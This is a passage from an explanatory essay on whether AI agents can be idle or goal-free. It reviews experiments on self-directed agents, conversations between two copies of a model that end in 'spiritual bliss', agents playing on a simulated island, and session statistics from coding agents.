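Szeider thinks the patterns most plausibly come from training on human-written text. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) offer some support in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*. They instructed a small model to propose its own task whenever a user gave it none, and it chose to write a calculator, a password generator and several programs for checking prime and square numbers, all common exercises in such models' training data. But all six of Szeider's models learned from human text, so that shared training can't explain why GPT-5 always built things and Opus 4.1 always philosophised. Szeider suggests that GPT-5 and o3 also have a strong training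 bias towards completing tasks, which seems likely, though his experiment doesn't test it.

Each model's consistency is slightly less impressive than it looks because Szeider used settings that allow little variation in output. Three similar runs of one model are therefore weaker evidence than similar behavior from three people would be. Still, Grok 4 showed all three patterns, and its setting allowed the least variation.

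The experiment gives much less information about idleness, because the agents had little chance to stop. The instructions described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and said it "must proactively choose what to explore". Whenever it finished a response, the software immediately called it again. The software was also set up to flag notes that became too repetitive, although this rarely happened within ten cycles. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the point was to observe what an agent investigates when it is free to choose. These agents therefore had a vague task, much like the students whom Wilson and colleagues asked to entertain themselves with their thoughts.

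### Conversations between copies of a model

For its 2025 system card on Claude Opus 4 (a report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing the nature of consciousness. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with emoji, Sanskrit or blank messages. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, one of the researchers recalls being startled to find that basically all of the transcripts followed the same path.

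A model that writes the word "silence" in brackets is still producing text, and it did so because the conversation kept going, so the blank messages may not indicate an idle or meditating mind. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before any emoji or silence appeared. The model also reached the same blissful state even in tests where it had a specific task or role, within 50 turns about 13 per cent of the time, which looks more like mind-wandering than idleness.

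In 2026, Anthropic reported a larger comparison in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. Spiritual bliss appeared in 32 per cent of Opus 4.1's conversations and disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 most often ended by exchanging single emoji (66 and 57 per cent of conversations). With Mythos Preview, 55 per cent of conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't end. The models were right that they couldn't end it, because the set-up always supplied another turn.

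Anthropic observed "a lack of directedness in the absence of an external objective" across its models. Some conversations opened with a small invented task, but this structure faded within a few turns. After that, the models either signalled that the conversation should end or drifted into repetitive loops. This is the best evidence so far that a language model can run without a goal. In Szeider's experiment, by contrast, some projects lasted all ten cycles, possibly because his agents could write down a plan and received a note from themselves in every cycle, while the copies in Anthropic's conversations had only each other's messages.

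Other research suggests how such drift could happen without a goal. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics. They represented the text's meaning as numbers and found that each model's debates ended in a distinct region, even when the copies had neutral roles. They mention a proposal that spiritual bliss arises because each copy sends back a slightly stronger version of the other's tendencies. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), most conversations ended with two models repeating each other's last message until the 25-turn limit.

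A system can repeatedly settle into the same state without pursuing it. A marble, for example, rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever someone drops it, but it doesn't represent the bottom as an outcome. To show that spiritual bliss was a goal, a researcher would need evidence that the models represented it in advance and took different routes to it when something got in the way.

### Thirty hours on an island

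In *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), thirteen agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, each controlled a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. They had no task or score, but a file described them as curious and easily bored. Over thirty hours they climbed hills, stacked towers and went bowling with the rock. One drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours, first checking a list of what it had already drawn. Another set a record of fifty juggling catches, worked out that the cube had never really been in the air, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Cancelling the record shows that this agent had adopted a goal, even though nobody gave it one and nothing depended on the result.

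The agents also rested. After building a spiral galaxy out of cubes, one wrote that it was resting on the edge of it. It then answered each prompt to continue with a single dot and took no action on the island. This comes closer to idleness than anything in the other experiments, because the agent did almost nothing even though it was running and had a body and objects it could move.

It is hard to tell how common this was. Cloos and colleagues used a language model to label the recordings and told it to ignore anything shorter than five minutes, so it counted brief pauses as part of whatever came before or after.

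Cloos and colleagues also worked against idleness. The agents frequently ended their turn as if they had finished, and each time they received the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Even so, they became less active after a few hours and often fell into what the researchers call idling loops, so the researchers reset each session every hour, keeping only the agent's files. The resets make sense in a study of play, but they removed much of the behaviour that a study of idleness would measure. The finding that the agents didn't simply wait therefore applies to agents restarted every hour.

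Describing the agents as curious seems to have mattered less. Five more agents were given a much shorter prompt without that description, though they still received the message telling them not to stop, and their range of activities wasn't clearly different. The model made more difference. Five agents running GPT-5.5 spent more of their time resting or working on their own files than the Claude agents did.

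### A design for spontaneous thought

An engineer might try to build idle thought into an agent deliberately. In *Unified Mind Model*, written in 2023, Hu and Ying (2025) contrast goal-directed thought with spontaneous thought, which they regard as a form of exploration that helps people plan, remember and create. They suggest that artificial agents would need spontaneous thought to have a rich inner world.

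They neither built nor tested it. Their system, MindOS, has one mode for carrying out tasks, another for learning new solutions and a third for giving preset responses to triggers. They write that existing designs, including their own, are built around goal-directed thought, and that modeling spontaneous thought is still an open problem.

Instructing an agent to daydream wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent told to let its mind wander has been given a task. Murray and Krasich raised the same puzzle about people who intend to let their minds wander. Feeding the agent random words would make its text more varied, but it might still work diligently on each word in turn. Irving's idea of guidance suggests a better test. A researcher could interrupt the agent mid-thought and see whether it later returns to that thought. If the mind-wandering mode worked, the agent usually wouldn't return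 to the thought, though it usually would in its task mode.

### No goal, an adopted goal and not running

The same test helps separate the cases in these experiments. Suppose a researcher takes a cube away from an agent's half-built tower. If the agent has adopted finishing the tower as a goal, it will tend to fetch another cube. If it has no goal, it will carry on with whatever comes next, as two models exchanging emoji presumably would if one emoji went missing. If it isn't running, it will do nothing until something starts it again.

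An agent's adopted goal may depend on its saved files or on a lasting tendency in the model. Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of one building technique from an agent's files, and the number of towers it built in an hour fell from six to two. A researcher could similarly delete every mention of an unfinished project. If the agent never resumed the project, the goal had depended on the files. If it kept starting similar projects, as GPT-5 did in all three of Szeider's runs, the model would have a lasting tendency to adopt goals of that kind.

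Agents are often not running. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examines 35,037 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work. The median session was active for only 20 per cent of its lifetime. The rest was spent waiting, for example for a person to approve a step, and most waits lasted between one and ten minutes. Engineers call these intervals idle, but they are more like a paused task than a person's idleness, because the model does no work on the session during them and the agent resumes its task when the approval arrives.

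Agents can also stop by themselves when the set-up allows it. In *Compiled Agency* (2026), coding agents had to write programs that play computer games, and they were not told of any budget or deadline. How long they worked depended mostly on the underlying model and hardly at all on the game. For seven of the nine models, the last test before stopping was usually a re-run of an unchanged program. Each session ended when the agent stopped, so the sessions don't show what an agent would do next if it had free time.

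The main difficulty in comparing agents with people is that agents usually have no state like that of the woman on the step, who can be awake, aware of the cat and ready to jump up without doing anything. A language model runs only when something calls it, and it then has to produce some output, even if only a dot. Researchers studying agents of the usual design therefore see either activity or a system that is switched off, and have to look for idleness in the least purposeful parts of the activity.

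For Claude Opus 4's 2025 system card, Anthropic gave the model pairs of tasks and asked it to complete whichever it preferred. Some pairs included options such as "Do nothing". The model ranked 87 per cent of harmful tasks below the average for these options, and 90 per cent of the other tasks above it. It also preferred tasks that left it free to choose what to do. But the model was only choosing how to answer a single request, so the experiment doesn't show how it would spend an hour without any.

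A better experiment would let an agent act, shut itself down, or stay on and watch its surroundings for any length of time, without prompting it to continue. An agent that often chose to watch, and didn't return to an earlier project afterwards, could plausibly be called idle. Researchers would still have to rule out that it was waiting for instructions, since models train mostly on conversations in which someone eventually makes a request.
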